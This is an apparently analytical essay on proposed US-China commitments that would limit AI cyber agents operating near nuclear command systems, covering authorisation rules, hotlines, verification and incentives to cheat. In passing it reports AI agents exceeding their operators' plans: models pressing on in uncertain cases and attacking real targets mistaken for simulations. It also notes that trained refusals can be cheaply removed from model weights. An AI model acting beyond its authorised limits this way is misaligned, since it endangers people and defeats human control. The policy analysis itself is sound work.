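Brookings published two proposals in September 2026, according to AsiaOne. Under Sisson's, only humans would have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would draw red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and set up a military hotline for AI incidents.

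Under either proposal, an officer could apparently still order an AI agent to attack a rival's nuclear command network. Sisson's rule depends on who initiates the attack, while Jiang's depends on whether the AI carries it out autonomously. If the hackers in the November 2025 Chinese campaign had sent their agent to disable a missile-warning centre, the attack would have satisfied Sisson's rule because a person initiated it. But the agent would have done most of the work, so the attack might still have broken Jiang's rule, depending on how much independence counts as autonomy.

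Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy. In the dialogue in which he and Sisson take part, the American and Chinese teams have already each written a glossary so that each could see exactly what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Separate glossaries expose disagreements but don't settle them. It would probably be easier to leave the phrase out and list the decisions a person must make. For example, an officer would have to approve an agent's entry into each protected system.

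Jiang's earlier proposal, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), was to explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems inside each other's NC3, including by poisoning their data. This would prohibit attacks on those systems by human hackers as well as by AI agents, but it would not prohibit an AI agent from cutting an old radio link with no AI in it.

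### Proposals from outside the Brookings dialogue

A March 2026 Just Security article recommends that all states affirm that norms against attacking critical infrastructure, civilian targets and NC3 apply to highly autonomous cyber agents. Under its proposal, high-risk offensive operations would also need executive-level approval and a written risk assessment. But the 2015 UN norm does not clearly cover military systems, so there is hardly any norm against hacking NC3 to extend to these agents. Governments would first have to agree on one.

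The most detailed proposal predates today's agents. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) reports on four years of work by American and Chinese specialists convened by Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. It discusses a formal commitment not to carry out any cyber intrusion into "core" NC3, meaning the most important systems. It also discusses requiring senior leaders to authorise any cyber operation against NC3, leaving certain satellites alone, and controlling third parties.

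The Chinese participants generally welcomed the commitment on core NC3, while the American experts largely thought it inadvisable or impractical. This may be partly because the Chinese participants doubted that China could attack American NC3 effectively, so China would have been giving up little. It may have more to give up now if AI agents have narrowed the gap.

*"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (Kier, Rand and Thies, 2022) is addressed mainly to Washington and Moscow, but one of its proposals is for all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each would promise that only its head of state or government could order a cyber operation against another's nuclear or dual-use command systems. Kier and colleagues did not think a complete ban would be credible, because a leader who was certain that a nuclear attack was coming, and who could stop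 it by hacking, would hardly refuse to do so.

That is a reasonable point about the last hours before a war. But hackers need long preparation to get into a nuclear command network, so a leader who wants this last resort has to approve the intrusion months or years earlier. The exception could therefore permit the kind of peacetime intrusion that might frighten the other side. It would at least require a head of state to approve the intrusion personally, whereas Sisson's rule requires only a "human", who could be a junior operator.

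*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement that would borrow from the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give countries a forum for sharing information about AI-enabled military systems, especially those already in the field, but would not ban anything. Through the forum, a government could warn a rival about an accident before the rival misread it. According to the article, the agreement would probably work best in peacetime, and nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. Sharing information might also reveal a country's capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable.

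| Proposal | Who is bound | Systems covered | What it forbids | Does spying count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisson, September 2026 | US and China | NC3 and strategically important infrastructure | AI-enabled cyberattacks that no human initiated | Probably not; the rule concerns attacks |
| Jiang, September 2026 | US and China | Nuclear command systems, with protections for energy, finance and healthcare | Autonomous attacks by AI | Probably not, for the same reason |
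| Jiang, May 2026 | US and China | AI systems within NC3 | Attacks by anyone, including data poisoning | Probably not |
| March 2026 recommendation | All states | NC3, critical infrastructure and civilian targets | Attacks by highly autonomous agents; high-risk operations without executive approval | Unclear |
| Levite and colleagues, 2021 | US and China | Core NC3 | Any cyber intrusion | Yes |
| Kier and colleagues, 2022 | US, Russia, China, Britain and France | Nuclear and dual-use command systems | Cyber operations not ordered by the head of state or government | Probably; the text refers to "cyber operations" |
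| Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Countries that join | AI-enabled autonomous military systems | Nothing; it encourages them to share information | Does not arise |

The last column matters because a victim often cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack. A pledge that forbids only attacks would leave an AI agent free to copy data from a rival's warning network, and the rival might still panic when it found the agent.

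One argument for allowing spying, however, is that an intruder in a rival's NC3 may learn that the rival is not preparing to launch, which Levite and colleagues point out can be reassuring. Their proposed commitment would still bar cyber intrusions into core NC3, but governments could collect intelligence on each other's nuclear forces by other means. A pledge that barred only AI agents from spying would be less restrictive, since human hackers could continue. It would exclude AI agents because they are more likely than human hackers to do something their operators had not planned.

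The two governments may also want different kinds of text. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, recommends building on agreed military principles and not rushing into substantive military talks. He would extend the principle of human control to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential", and leave the definition to unofficial dialogues at first. Levite and colleagues found that Americans usually prefer to start with concrete problems, while the Chinese want trust first. A short statement of principle would suit Beijing better, but only detailed wording would resolve most of the difficulties below.

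### Naming the protected systems

A list of protected systems would show an enemy what to attack, but without one an AI agent may be unable to identify the systems it should avoid. Levite and colleagues suggest three ways to address this problem.

The most ambitious option is a general description that both countries accept. It could cover command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, the links between all of these, and essential support such as power supplies. This would reveal very little. A team of human hackers with good intelligence could apply much of the description, but an agent inside a regional electricity network would have to work out whether a particular substation powers a command bunker. Anthropic's models often carried on in uncertain cases of this kind, so a vague description could be a poor safeguard.

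Alternatively, each country could list only the systems it chooses to disclose. The other side could then enter any system left off the list by accident without breaking the promise. For example, if a country listed its warning radars but not the data links behind them, the pledge would not protect those links. Yet an agent is more likely to enter a data link by accident than to attack a well-known radar by mistake.

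Scrambling the list of protected network addresses would not reliably keep it secret. The owner could run each address through a one-way mathematical function and share only the results, which would let an agent check an address without reading the list. But IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so one computer could run them all through the same function within minutes and find the matches. Closed military networks would need some other identifier, which outsiders are not supposed to know.

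Under the third suggestion, which needs no list, both countries would promise to take extreme care. A country that found an intruder in what it considered core NC3 would tell the country it suspected. The suspected country would have to withdraw immediately unless it could give a reassuring explanation. If it was not responsible, it could help find out who was.

This seems the most practical of the three for AI agents, because neither side has to reveal anything until something goes wrong. The victim then has to admit that it has found the intruder, and it loses the chance to watch what the intruder does next. The victim could also falsely claim that an ordinary military network was core NC3. In peacetime the intruder would lose only some intelligence by leaving, so an occasional false claim would be tolerable. During a war, each side would have much more reason to make false claims and to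 ignore true ones.

### Satellites and shared networks

Systems with both nuclear and conventional roles are the hardest to classify. Levite and colleagues report that American officials expected NC3 to be "intertwined" with a planned network linking sensors and communications across the armed forces. China may already use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles.

If a non-interference pledge covered systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, the United States would have to spare the network that directs conventional missiles at its own bases and ships. A president would be very unlikely to agree to that in a war over Taiwan. Countries would also have an incentive to route more conventional traffic through protected equipment. If the pledge left shared systems out, it would not cover the places where an agent is most likely to enter NC3 by accident.

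Commercial satellites add to the difficulty. Jiang describes Chinese concern that Starlink, the American satellite internet network, could quickly take on a military role in a crisis. He also warns that cyberattacks on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command. China would be reluctant to promise to leave alone a commercial network it regarded as a military threat, even if the network carried some nuclear traffic. Jiang suggests that the United States and China explore how to identify the shared systems whose disruption would be most easily misunderstood, and avoid attacking them.

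A pledge to exclude AI agents would still let human teams attack a shared satellite, so the United States and China could apply it to a much wider set of systems than they would ever agree to leave alone completely. This advantage will shrink if AI agents become so much better than people at these attacks that giving up the agents amounts to giving up the target.

The pledge would also have to define an AI cyber agent. Human hackers increasingly use AI to write code and look for flaws, so a government could describe almost any operation as human with AI assistance. A workable test might be whether the software can move to a new machine without a person's approval. This test would also cover self-spreading malware such as NotPetya, which contained no AI agent, but there is little reason to want such malware near NC3 either.

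A test based on behaviour would also stay useful for longer than one based on a type of model. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that fast technological change is a smaller obstacle to agreements than people often think, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. They may adopt hacking agents faster, because these need no new ships or aircraft and can run on computers a government already has.

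### Agents that strike back or spread

The human-authorisation rule is hard to apply to Jiang's example of a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity. Suppose an American agent detects an intrusion, traces it to a Chinese military server and disables the server. The officer who switched the agent on months earlier knew nothing about this response. China could reject an American claim that a human, rather than the machine, had initiated it.

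The pledge would need to say that switching on an automatic response in advance does not count as authorising the resulting attack. A simpler solution is to limit where defensive agents may act. They could block, remove and study intruders on networks that their own state operates or has permission to defend, but could not follow them into other networks. This would also protect against a third country that routed an attack through a server linked to China's nuclear systems to provoke an American response.

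A clause about networks that a state has permission to defend would still create a political problem, because it would allow American "hunt-forward" operations to continue. In these operations, US teams look for intruders on other countries' networks with those countries' permission. Jiang reports that Chinese specialists worry about them, and China fears they could support wider attacks.

A pledge would also have to say whether it is broken when an agent that copies itself reaches NC3 by accident. A promise not to direct agents at NC3 would not cover an agent that got there by itself, while a promise that agents will not operate there would make even an accident a violation and might discourage the owner from admitting it. Levite and colleagues suggest promising extra caution to stop the effects of other operations from spreading into core NC3. That is sensible, but anyone whose operation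 did spread there would claim to have been careful.

A pledge would be better if it separated the duty to act from the question of blame. Whenever an agent turned up in protected NC3, its owner would have to stop it and tell the other side, regardless of why it was there. The two governments could argue later about whether the owner had been negligent.

The pledge would also have to define "stop". Some proposed safeguards would make an agent delete itself when it behaved abnormally or when its owner sent a signal. If an agent deleted itself from a warning computer, the victim might think a hacker was destroying evidence, and the deletion could damage the computer. The pledge should require the owner to halt the agent and help the victim find every remaining copy. Governments would resist this because it would expose some of their hacking methods.

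### Allies, contractors and criminals

A pledge between two governments would be of limited use if either could have someone else carry out the operations it prohibits. Levite and colleagues propose that each country control anyone who acts under its direction, operates from its territory or uses capabilities it developed, as well as allies over whom it has considerable influence. On this point, the American experts stressed the shared interest in this commitment, while the Chinese experts doubted it was feasible in the political climate of the time.

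The clause about capabilities would need rewriting for AI. The hackers in the November 2025 campaign were probably working for China, but their agent was an American product. If "capabilities developed by them" included products made by a country's companies, the United States would be responsible for that operation, and China would be responsible for what anyone did with a freely available Chinese model. The clause should cover tools that a government built or bought for its own operations, and leave general-purpose models to a separate duty to take reasonable precautions.

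If a contractor runs an AI agent on a government's orders, the government should answer for the agent just as it would for its own officers. The Hugging Face incident was different, because OpenAI was running its own test and no government had asked for a break-in. If such agents entered a foreign warning network, the most the US government could be expected to do is make the company stop them and pass on what it learned. For this to work, companies would have to report such incidents to their government quickly.

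Private companies' testing practices may also make the pledge easier to write. Perry World House points out that these practices are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing secret programmes. For example, both countries could require any agent used near military networks to first pass a published test of whether it stays within stated limits.

A government can promise to investigate and stop criminals on its territory, but it can't honestly guarantee that none of them will ever enter a rival's NC3. The United States could ask an ally such as Britain to make the same pledge, but could not make it on Britain's behalf. Jiang suggests using existing relationships to reach other nuclear-armed states, with China talking to Pakistan and the United States talking to India.

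### An agent in an air-defence network

Kier and colleagues give temporarily disabling air defences as an example of a limited operation that a state might consider safe. Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are fighting a small conventional war. A commander in A approves an AI agent to disable B's air-defence network in one region during an air raid. The agent's planned route is closed, but it finds a relay station that connects the radars to the missile batteries. The relay also carries orders to a nuclear missile brigade. Its traffic is encrypted, and the agent's instructions do not mention the relay.

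The table shows what each commitment would permit, assuming that it applies in wartime and that the relay counts as NC3.

| What happens at the relay | Human-authorisation rule | Exclusion pledge | Non-interference pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent passes through and changes nothing | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| The agent disables the relay without asking | Depends on the wording | Forbids it | Forbids it |
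| An officer approves, and the agent disables the relay | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Human hackers disable the relay | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |

The human-authorisation rule is unclear in the second case because a person did start the operation. If approving the mission is enough, the rule permits the accident it was supposed to prevent. The rule has to require that a person approve the attack on that particular relay, knowing it may carry nuclear orders.

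The last three cases look the same to country B, which loses a link to some of its nuclear missiles during an air raid. Its leaders would be just as alarmed if a person had made the decision. Only the non-interference pledge forbids all of these, but it is also the pledge country A would be least willing to keep during a war. Levite and colleagues include the option of applying their restraints only in peacetime. That would make agreement easier, but a peacetime-only pledge would have no effect on this scenario.

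Under the human-authorisation rule or the exclusion pledge, country A would have to make the agent stop whenever its classification of the next system was uncertain. This would be difficult because most of the stops could be false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of military relays carry nuclear orders, and that the agent flags 95% of those but also 10% of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 relays, it would flag 9 or 10 of the 10 that are nuclear-linked, along with 99 ordinary ones. An officer would receive about 108 requests, more than nine in ten of them false alarms.

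After a few dozen approval requests, a busy officer might start approving everything, which is the nominal human control Sun warned about. A less cautious agent would send fewer requests but enter more nuclear-linked relays. Better intelligence about the relays would help with both problems, so the stopping rule works best for a state that already knows its rival's networks well.

Country A could adopt such a rule without an agreement. Levite and colleagues recommend that each government review cyber operations for their political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal consequences, and point out that it could do so in secret. *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (Perkovich and Levite, 2021) argues that China and the United States could each take such steps without waiting for the other. A secret rule would make an accident less likely, but it would not reassure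 a rival that had just found an agent in its network.

### Whether a hotline would help

Jiang's hotline is meant to let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before the other treats it as a deliberate attack. In his May paper, he also suggested new crisis lines such as CATALINK for extreme situations, including cyberattacks or AI interference that knock out power and communications.

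The main doubt is whether anyone in Beijing would answer. Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, even though the two militaries already had a crisis line. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who attributes the problem to the Chinese system, in which junior officers have little freedom to talk to Americans and nobody wants to until the top leadership has agreed on a response. That "may take days if not longer", but a missile warning would leave only minutes.

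The calls in 2023 went unanswered by choice, so a more robust telephone line would not fix this. It might help to agree in advance on a few standard messages that duty officers could send and acknowledge without asking permission. The 1989 US-Soviet agreement used standard phrases in a similar way. With such messages, a duty officer in Beijing could confirm that a message had arrived and that technicians were checking, without saying who was at fault. Chinese leaders would have to authorize this in peacetime, and Freeman's account suggests they would find that uncomfortable.

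The balloon is also an imperfect comparison. In 2023 China was the accused and had little to gain from an awkward conversation. It would have a much stronger reason to call if it found what looked like an American agent in its own warning network. Washington and Beijing have also since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so both see some value in one. But if a Chinese agent were found in an American network, China would again be the accused.

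Even a prompt answer might contain little information, because the owner might not yet know that the agent was its own. OpenAI did not know this at first in the Hugging Face case. A government in that position could honestly say only that it was investigating, which is also what a government preparing an attack would say.

The hotline would be more useful if the message included a claim the victim could check. The suspected owner could announce that it would halt all its agents on the victim's military networks at a stated time, and the victim could watch whether the activity stopped. An attacker that still needed those agents would lose something by halting them, so the halt would be better evidence than a denial. The halt would be less convincing if the attacker had already left behind code that could act later without further instructions.

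## Whether such a pledge could be believed

A government that has already found an intruder could be helped by watching whether agents stop on schedule. Most of the time it would have no such incident to study and would still have to judge whether its rival was keeping the pledge. It can count missile silos from space, but it has no comparable way to see what a rival's hackers are preparing.

### Why inspectors would have little to count

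Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, describes a cyber weapon as code with three parts: a route to the target, an exploit that uses a flaw in the target's software, and a payload that does what the attacker wants. The route to the target is often ordinary. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, hackers hid their code in a routine update to widely used network software.

An inspector checking such a pledge would have to read the code, which would ruin it as a weapon, because a country that knows which flaw the code exploits can fix that flaw. Code is also easy to copy and move, so not finding it in one building would prove little. Roguski concludes that inspectors would need access to a government's entire network, which no state would accept.

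A pledge covering AI cyber agents would also be hard to verify because the agent that attacks a missile-warning centre could be the same program that tests a bank's defences, with different instructions. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI systems with nuclear missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No such measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm, and techniques for studying a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to settle disagreements between experts.

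Researchers have proposed many ways to verify agreements about AI, but most concern the training of very large models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss inspecting data centres, building chips that report their own location, and re-running a sample of a country's declared work on computers that both sides trust. These methods rely on the scale of training, which takes thousands of chips for a leading model. Running a cyber agent takes far fewer, and an intelligence agency could do it on its own premises. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods needed years of research, but were more hopeful about whistleblowers and interviews, which have worked before. Those might suit this problem quite well, since some people would know about a planned operation against NC3, but few officers in any country would dare to tell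 a foreign government.

Some specialists have therefore given up on controlling the tools. The researcher Pleil told Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* that states should ban certain actions instead, because inspections of cyber weapons would be too intrusive. All three NC3 commitments already take this form, since they restrict where and how a state may use its agents, not which agents it may own. Compliance then depends on the victim noticing the intrusion and working out who was behind it. Euronews (2024) notes that attribution has become more feasible and could be a basis for punishing the use of cyber weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* considers cyber agreements unlikely if governments cannot detect cheating.

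### The danger of being open

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states turn down arms control agreements because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is cheating. They would also learn things that could help their own side in a war. Arms races are expensive, so both sides should otherwise prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong for less money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to exploit what it has seen, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

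Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. A government that refused to open its nuclear command network to inspectors could likewise be suspected of breaking its pledge when it was only protecting the network.

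States have agreed to limit arms when they could watch each other without inspectors, or when they could limit what inspectors saw. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks were. In the 1980s the United States dropped its demand to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time. It settled for intrusive inspections at one factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

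Coe and Vaynman only briefly mention cyber weapons, which they consider harder to limit than warships of similar importance, but their argument applies well to NC3. The United States would not let Chinese inspectors visit its hacking units to check that no American agent was in a Chinese warning network, because the inspectors would see American tools and learn about other targets. China would not let American inspectors join a search of the network, because they would learn how it fits together, which is what an attacker most needs to know.

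China can search its own network for intruders without American inspectors, just as the superpowers used their own satellites to check the missile limits of 1972. A pledge about NC3 would likewise have to rely on each side's own monitoring.

Better technology will not necessarily make inspections more acceptable. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to limits on training AI and warns that AI tools that are better at finding violations are also better at extracting secrets from the same data. A state that fears this will share less, which will lead its rival to demand more. Daley also notes that governments decide politically how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. No expert had calculated either number. The treaty they signed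 that year did not cover underground tests.

### When cheating pays

A government that cares only about its own gains and losses will keep a pledge if:

G < d × L

A state has a reason to keep the pledge if d × L is greater than G, where G is what it would gain by cheating, d is the chance that the victim detects the cheating and identifies the state responsible, and L is what that state would then lose, such as trade, cooperation or the other side's restraint. If G is 10 and L is 50, d has to be more than 20%. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of G to L matters.

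This is a simplified version of the condition that Coe and Vaynman derive for agreements without inspections:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates, which is the most the cheater can lose. W is what the cheater could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if the agreement collapsed, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. S corresponds to L, the right-hand side to G, and the part in square brackets to d.

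The brackets contain λ because Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state will show off its strength to get a better bargain, which reveals that it cheated. A state with a secret way into enemy NC3 has to hide it, or the victim will close it, so λ is zero for that state. Suppose λ is 30% for a state building warships, and τ is 10% for both. The state building warships then has a 37% chance of exposure, and the state preparing a cyberattack has a 10% chance. With G at 10 and L at 50, the first state would comply and the second would cheat. But a weapon that its owner cannot mention is of little use in peacetime bargaining, so G may also be lower for the second state.

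War changes both G and L. In peacetime, access to enemy NC3 is a precaution that a state may never use, but in a war it might save a city. Many of the usual penalties also disappear, because the two countries have already stopped trading and started shooting at each other. The figures below are invented, but the direction of change is realistic:

| | G | L | d needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 10 | 50 | over 20% |
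| Crisis | 20 | 40 | over 50% |
| War | 40 | 30 | even certain detection is not enough |

The pledge is weakest in wartime, when an intrusion would be most dangerous. The results of *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, in which most teams with an exploit used it after the invasion, are consistent with this. The risk that the victim responds to an intrusion with nuclear weapons does grow in wartime, but the attacker would face that risk even without a pledge, so it does not make the pledge any stronger.

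The value of d also depends on what the victim has to prove. Suppose it notices half of all intrusions and traces 70% of those to the right country. A non-interference pledge requires no further proof, so d is 35%. Under an exclusion pledge, the victim also has to show that an AI agent, not a person, was responsible. If it can do this half the time, d falls to 17.5%. Under a human-authorisation rule, it would instead have to show that nobody gave the order, and the evidence for that is in the attacker's own records. If it succeeds one time in ten, d is 3.5%.

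The narrower commitments are less tempting to break, however. A state that breaks the exclusion pledge gains only whatever advantage agents have over its human hackers, and a state that breaks the human-authorisation rule merely saves itself an approval. With invented values for G and with L still at 50, the comparison might look like this:

| Commitment | G | d | d needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference pledge | 10 | 35% | over 20% |
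| Exclusion pledge | 3 | 17.5% | over 6% |
| Human-authorisation rule | 1 | 3.5% | over 2% |

With these numbers, all three would hold in peacetime, but the exclusion pledge would fail if agents became so much better than people that G rose above 8.75.

Wrong accusations make every version harder to sustain, because a state has less reason to be honest if it may be punished anyway. If an honest state has a 5% chance of being blamed for someone else's intrusion, the condition becomes G < (d − 0.05) × L. If G is 10 and L is 50, d must then exceed 25%.

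### Public orders and senior approval

The simplest way for a government to make its promise more convincing is to publish an order that forbids its forces to send AI agents into foreign NC3. A published order gives officers a clear rule and gives critics something to quote if the government breaks it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call this "tying hands", because the government suffers politically only if it breaks its word. They examine a much larger promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. But they also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that the political damage from breaking one's word can make such assurances credible.

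Less is at stake in a pledge about NC3, so a moderate political cost might be enough in peacetime. But Patell and Guest's two main worries still apply. The gains from cheating may grow much larger after the government makes the promise, and a new leader may want different things. President Trump replaced his predecessor's memorandum on military AI, and a later president could also replace an order about agents. A rival would also have to consider whether a secret order overrode the public one.

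Spending money would be a poor way to show good faith because, as Patell and Guest point out, a state planning to cheat would gladly pay the same amount to look trustworthy. A credible signal has to burden a cheater more than it burdens an honest state.

Requiring senior approval mainly affects people inside the government. Gartzke and Lindsay recommend that, at a minimum, the president and the secretary of defense understand and authorise any cyber operation against NC3, though they admit the technical details make this difficult. This requirement would stop a commander from approving such an operation as a routine matter. The rival would never see the approvals, but it would know that the president could not blame an intrusion on a junior officer without admitting that the approval system had failed.

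Informing Congress would add some outside control. Under American law the president normally has to tell the intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only a small group of congressional leaders, or explain afterwards "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest tightening these exceptions and ending the special secrecy available to the Pentagon's most sensitive programmes when they produce AI-derived weapons. If a president had to tell members of the opposing party about every operation against foreign NC3, he would find it harder to break a published promise quietly. Congress would also have to change the separate rules under which the armed forces do much of their hacking. China has no opposition party, so it could not offer a similar check.

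A government could also give up some of its capability by disclosing software flaws it has found. Roguski reports that even states with disclosure policies reveal only about 90% of the flaws they find, and that a White House official once compared immediate disclosure to "unilateral disarmament". *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) treats the handling of such flaws as one of the most concrete places to pursue cyber restraint. If the United States told China about a flaw in the software of a Chinese satellite ground station, China could repair it and so confirm that the United States had lost that way in. But Chinese officials would ask how the Americans had found the flaw and how many others they were keeping.

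### Limits inside the agent

A government can build restrictions into its agents, such as a list of forbidden systems or a rule to stop when in doubt. These are useful to its own commanders, who can test them, but they prove very little to a rival, who cannot tell whether the agent in the field has them. According to Patell and Guest, anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

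Secure hardware might help make such a pledge believable. Scher and Thiergart describe processors that run only code both sides have approved, so that a rival could test a model without being able to copy it. The owner would still have to prove that it used the same model in real operations, and existing chips may not be secure against a well-funded state. A test might also be misleading, since Anthropic's models sometimes mistook real targets for simulated ones and so attacked them.

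A tamper-evident log would be more useful after an incident. Each day the owner would calculate a short mathematical fingerprint of its agents' records and send it to the rival. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the operations, but if the owner later changed the records, they would no longer match it. With a suitable design, the owner could release a few entries and prove that they belonged to that day's log while keeping the rest secret. If an American agent was found in a Chinese warning network, the entries might show that officers had sent it to an air-defence network and that the agent had chosen its own route.

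Such a log could prove that nobody had rewritten the released entries since the agent made them, but not that the entries were true or that the United States had no other agents running without a log. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty with AI systems in general, since a rival needs to know both that the systems it has seen are safe and that there are no others. The log is therefore much better evidence about an agent the victim has already found than about whether more are hidden.

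Outsiders can check the limits set by AI developers more easily, at least for public models. If an American company trained its models to refuse to operate against nuclear command systems, Chinese researchers could try to make them do it. They would learn little about military versions, from which a government might remove the refusals. The result could still matter politically in Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

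Developers can also expose cheating by their customers, as Anthropic did in 2025 with a Chinese espionage campaign. A state that relies on a foreign company's model is therefore more likely to be exposed, but it can avoid that risk by running a freely available model on its own computers.

### What the victim can find out for itself

The victim's own monitoring is probably the most convincing evidence, because it does not depend on the rival's honesty or require the victim to give anyone else access to its systems. In peacetime, the longer an intruder stays, the more likely the victim is to discover it. If the victim had a 2% chance each month of finding the intruder and identifying its owner, the chance would be about 22% over a year and 45% over two and a half years. A wartime attack that lasted an hour would give the victim much less time to do either.

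These numbers depend on how well the victim searches, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a network is free of intruders. Gartzke and Lindsay think intruders are more likely to make mistakes in complicated and sensitive systems. They also expect attribution to be fairly easy in a crisis, when few countries would have a reason to intrude, though it could be disastrous if a third country posed as the rival and the victim blamed the wrong one.

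The victim may also find it hard to use what it discovers. To convince allies or impose sanctions, it might have to reveal how it caught the intruder, and the next intruder could then evade that method. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Carnegie and Carson on this problem, which affects the enforcement of arms agreements generally. A state that keeps its evidence secret may therefore be sure that its rival cheated but unable to punish it much, which lowers L.

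Separating nuclear from conventional networks would make the victim's evidence clearer, because the owner of an agent found in a purely nuclear network would have a weaker excuse. It would also make the pledge easier for an honest rival to keep, though it would not prove anything about the rival's intentions. But Schneider warns that a purely nuclear network with few hubs is a more tempting target.

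An agreed inquiry could settle some questions that monitoring leaves unanswered. The victim would hand over samples of the code it had found, and the suspected owner would release the relevant log entries. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled partly on talks between the American and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

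An inquiry would take weeks, so it could not help a leader during a missile warning. Its main value would be to build a record of how each government behaved after earlier incidents. A neutral investigator might protect both sides' secrets, but the infiltration of the Iraq inspections shows why governments might not trust one.

### Why armed forces want access to enemy NC3

Even a perfectly verifiable pledge might fail because governments do not want to give up the access it forbids. Access to a rival's command network could show whether the rival was preparing to launch, and few sources of intelligence would be closer to the launch order. The Cipher Brief argues that without information on an adversary's intentions and movements before a launch, leaders could face rushed choices with catastrophic consequences, though it does not specifically recommend hacking NC3.

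The same access might stop missiles from leaving the ground. American planners call this "left of launch", after its place on a timeline of a missile's flight. President Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, called for ways to defeat missiles before launch. In April 2026 a general testified that the shield would include left-of-launch attacks, a phrase that often refers to cyberattacks, according to The Washington Times (2026).

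A non-interference pledge would conflict with a plan to stop a nuclear missile by hacking the command systems of nuclear forces. An exclusion pledge would conflict with it if AI agents did the hacking. Even a one-in-ten chance of stopping a missile aimed at a city is worth a great deal, so a president would be reluctant to promise not to try.

Cyberattacks are less certain to provide that chance. The analyst Todd Harrison told The Washington Times (2025) that jamming and hacking before launch might work at first but have uncertain results in combat, because the enemy would adapt. He called tracking and destroying the launchers and their command systems the most obvious method. A speaker in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* connected options for stopping missiles before launch with the bases and overflight rights that allies provide, which suggests that these options include much more than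 hacking. A state that gave up AI agents would therefore still have several ways to attack missiles before launch, including human hackers, although some of them are more likely than an intrusion to start a nuclear war.

Gartzke and Lindsay warn that secret access to an adversary's nuclear command systems makes a state bolder, but they still expect states to want it as insurance in case deterrence fails. They think the United States would have strong reasons to prepare cyber operations against these systems, even if it would benefit from an agreement that kept the capability away from others.

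### Binding only the honest

A pledge might restrain countries with a free press and an active legislature but have little effect on secretive ones. If the United States cheated, an insider might tell a journalist. Coe and Vaynman note that during the Cold War, American officials believed their country's openness put it at a disadvantage relative to the Soviet Union. In the condition, d would be higher for Washington than for Beijing, so China would have better grounds for believing the American promise than the United States would have for believing China's.

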